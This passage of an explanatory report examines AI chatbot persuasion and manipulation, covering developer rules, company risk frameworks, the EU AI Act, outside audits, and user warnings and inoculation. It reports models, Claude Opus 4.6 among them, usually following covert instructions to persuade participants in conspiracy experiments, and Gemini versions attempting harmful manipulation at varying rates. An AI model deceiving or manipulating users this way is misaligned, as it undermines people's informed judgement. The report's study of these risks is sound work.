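Anthropic doesn't count it as lying when Claude argues a side at a user's request. This exception makes sense when the person who asks is also the one listening. In the conspiracy experiments, however, the researchers gave the instructions without the participants' knowledge, and Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the three models that usually complied.

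Outsiders can test a model against its developer's published rules, but publishing rules doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' own rules. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84%, but each company wrote its own rules, so the two scores don't show which model is less manipulative.

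### Company risk policies

AI companies also have policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, originally tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. The revised framework covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and that would cause immediate or irreversible harm. "Severe" means something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

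In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm at scale.

The companies seem to differ mainly over what such a policy is for. OpenAI's is for catastrophes that happen quickly or can't be reversed, which persuasion doesn't fit well because most shifts in political views fade within months. Google DeepMind's allows for harm that builds up over many conversations. The evidence so far doesn't show chatbots causing harm on the scale either company has in mind. But a company whose policy doesn't track persuasion at all may have less reason to keep measuring it.

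A threshold doesn't help much if tests can't detect whether a model has crossed it. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but said it found no evidence that the model was more successful. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled compared with Gemini 2.5, although the data were so sparse that this could be chance. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro is more persuasive. That is a fair guess, but the test was too small to settle the question, so Google should run a larger one.

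### The European Union's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
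3. As a result, someone makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans can apply even if no one intended the harm.

The table applies the main ban to some invented cases. A court might decide the less clear ones differently.

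| Case | Does the main ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A group's chatbot cites invented laboratory reports to stop parents vaccinating, and children catch measles | Probably |
| A group that sincerely but wrongly thinks the vaccine is dangerous has a chatbot present its real reasons | No, because it uses no manipulative or deceptive technique |
| A health agency's chatbot poses as a nurse and persuades a father to vaccinate his healthy daughter | Probably not, because the decision is unlikely to cause significant harm |
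| A chatbot invents documents to convince someone that the Moon landings were faked | Probably not, because the belief leads to no harmful decision |
| An assistant slips one-sided but accurate arguments into its answers before an election | Unclear, because it would be hard to prove impaired decisions or significant harm |

Sincere mistakes matter most for accuracy, because people who are sincere but wrong can spread false beliefs as widely as liars can. But banning such mistakes would require courts to rule on the truth of almost any public argument. The law instead targets the worst methods of persuasion when they are likely to cause serious harm, and leaves most false persuasion legal.

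The Act also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is already obvious. This requirement took effect in August 2026 and exempts some law enforcement systems. It addresses the kind of secrecy that upset people in the Reddit experiment, but it doesn't require companies to disclose who is paying for a chatbot, what its instructions are, or which conclusion it is meant to promote.

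Knowing that an AI is speaking may not make people harder to persuade. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), cited in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), states its finding in its title. In the debunking experiments, the label weakened persuasion about vaccines but not about conspiracy theories in general, so labels can also weaken persuasion that corrects false beliefs. The label is a weak defence against false claims, though people still have a right to know what they are talking to.

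### Checking chatbots from outside

Outsiders can look for a slant by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and comparing the answers. They need many answers to each question, because a chatbot's replies vary even when nobody has changed it. If half of its answers about a tax normally favour the tax, an auditor needs nearly 400 answers before a change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. A computer program can easily collect that many.

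An audit like this could detect a political instruction that a company had added to its chatbot, if the auditors asked about the subject the instruction covers. The hidden arguments in the eight-week field experiment came up so rarely that an auditor who asked mostly about recipes would probably have missed them.

Comparing answers over time has other weaknesses. It won't reveal a slant that a chatbot has had from the start. Auditors may also miss a slant if the company gives different instructions to different users, or if the version they reach through a developer's interface differs from the one in the app. And answers may change for a good reason, such as new evidence about the tax, so someone still has to work out whether the new answers are worse.

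Kowal and colleagues compared several versions of Gemini Pro released over about a year and found that the rate of harmful persuasion attempts rose and fell sharply, with no overall trend. Without repeated outside audits, the public might not have known that a newer version was worse than an older one. But nothing forced Google to fix the problem before releasing the newer version.

### Warnings, practice and the other side's case

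Users can also learn to be more careful. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can sound confident while being wrong or unbalanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. GPT-4.1 then argued with people about housing policy in one experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political topics in the other. Both models argued against the person's opening view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle.

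The warning reduced the shift in people's views by an estimated 48%, with a plausible range from 37% to 60%. That figure may overstate the effect. When the researchers averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by about 2 points. People without a warning moved by about 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The warning clearly helps people resist, but it's hard to say by how much, because the two calculations weight the topics differently and the 8.4 figure is very imprecise.

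In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This didn't detectably strengthen the warning.

Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning protects people from false claims in particular. Their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides, and they didn't compare accurate conversations with misleading ones. The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI overall, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that its effect was fairly specific. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still discount everything a persuasive chatbot says, whether it's true or not.

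In experiments on true claims, a warning barely weakened the debunking of conspiracy theories but made ChatGPT noticeably less effective at correcting economic misconceptions.

If a warning weakens all persuasion equally, its value depends on how often chatbots mislead people. In the earlier example, people are 55% sure of a false conspiracy theory. An honest chatbot lowers their belief by 12 points, and a misleading one raises it by 14. A warning that halves both shifts would make these people more accurate on average only if more than about 38% of the conversations were misleading. Below that level, it would make them less accurate on average because it would also weaken the honest chatbot's corrections. A warning therefore makes more sense for a chatbot run by a political campaign than for one with a good record of accuracy.

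A different approach is to let people practise spotting bad arguments. Psychologists call this inoculation, because people meet a weakened form of a misleading argument before the full version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes using it for AI and cites a review which found that the protection extends to arguments the training didn't cover. It also describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about manipulation techniques.

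Those videos covered emotional language, scapegoating and false choices between two options. Chatbots persuade mostly by making many specific factual claims, so someone trained to notice emotional language could easily miss an invented statistic. Training about AI persuasion should probably teach people to ask what a chatbot has left out and to check the claim that matters most to them.

Users can also ask for the opposing case. The father might ask a chatbot for the best evidence that the measles vaccine is dangerous, and then for the best reply to it. Asking in a new conversation, without saying which answer he prefers, helps because the model may otherwise favour the view he seems to hold. Using a different company's chatbot would be better still, since the first company may have instructed its chatbot to argue weakly for the other side.

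There is little direct evidence on how well this works. It should help most when someone has heard only one side of a question that has good arguments on both. When the evidence strongly favors one side, two equally fluent cases could make a settled question look open. So the father should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side and what most experts think, then check a few of the sources himself.

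### Who decides what an AI may argue for

Several of these measures require someone to judge which claims are false or harmful. Critics object that this gives whoever decides power over public opinion. If one newspaper refuses to print an argument, another may print it. But if most people come to get their arguments from a few chatbots, and all of them refuse to argue for a view, that view could become much harder to defend.

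In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped about three months later, when more scientists and officials were taking the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously. Treating an open question as settled was enough to restrict a legitimate debate, even without malice.

AI developers partly accept the objection. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want to adjudicate morality broadly. Its early 2025 rules, as quoted by Maginative, included the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". Yet OpenAI still writes the Model Spec, and developers and users can adjust a model only within the limits it sets.

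Defenders of restrictions can reply that if a developer has no rules about persuasion, whoever writes the system prompt decides how the model persuades people, and that may be a campaign or an advertiser. The developer also can't avoid influencing what a model treats as true, because it chooses the training data and rewards some answers over others. Published rules at least let people see part of that influence and argue about it.

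This reply justifies having some rules, but not every rule. Hardly anyone reasonable would object if a model refused to argue for child abuse. A rule against invented evidence or false identities gives a company fairly little control over opinion, because people on every side can follow it and still make their case. A rule about which conclusions a model may defend gives the company much more control. The rule against omitting important context falls in between, since people who disagree about a tax will often disagree about which facts are important.

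If a doctor in 1975 had suspected that a bacterium caused stomach ulcers, an AI allowed to argue only for accepted conclusions would have refused to help make that case, and doctors might have stayed wrong about the cause for longer. A rule about methods of persuasion would have allowed the AI to help, but it would also let someone build a case against vaccines entirely from true facts. Developers can reduce that risk by having the AI say how strong the evidence is whenever it argues for an unpopular claim, though people will sometimes disagree about the strength of the evidence too.
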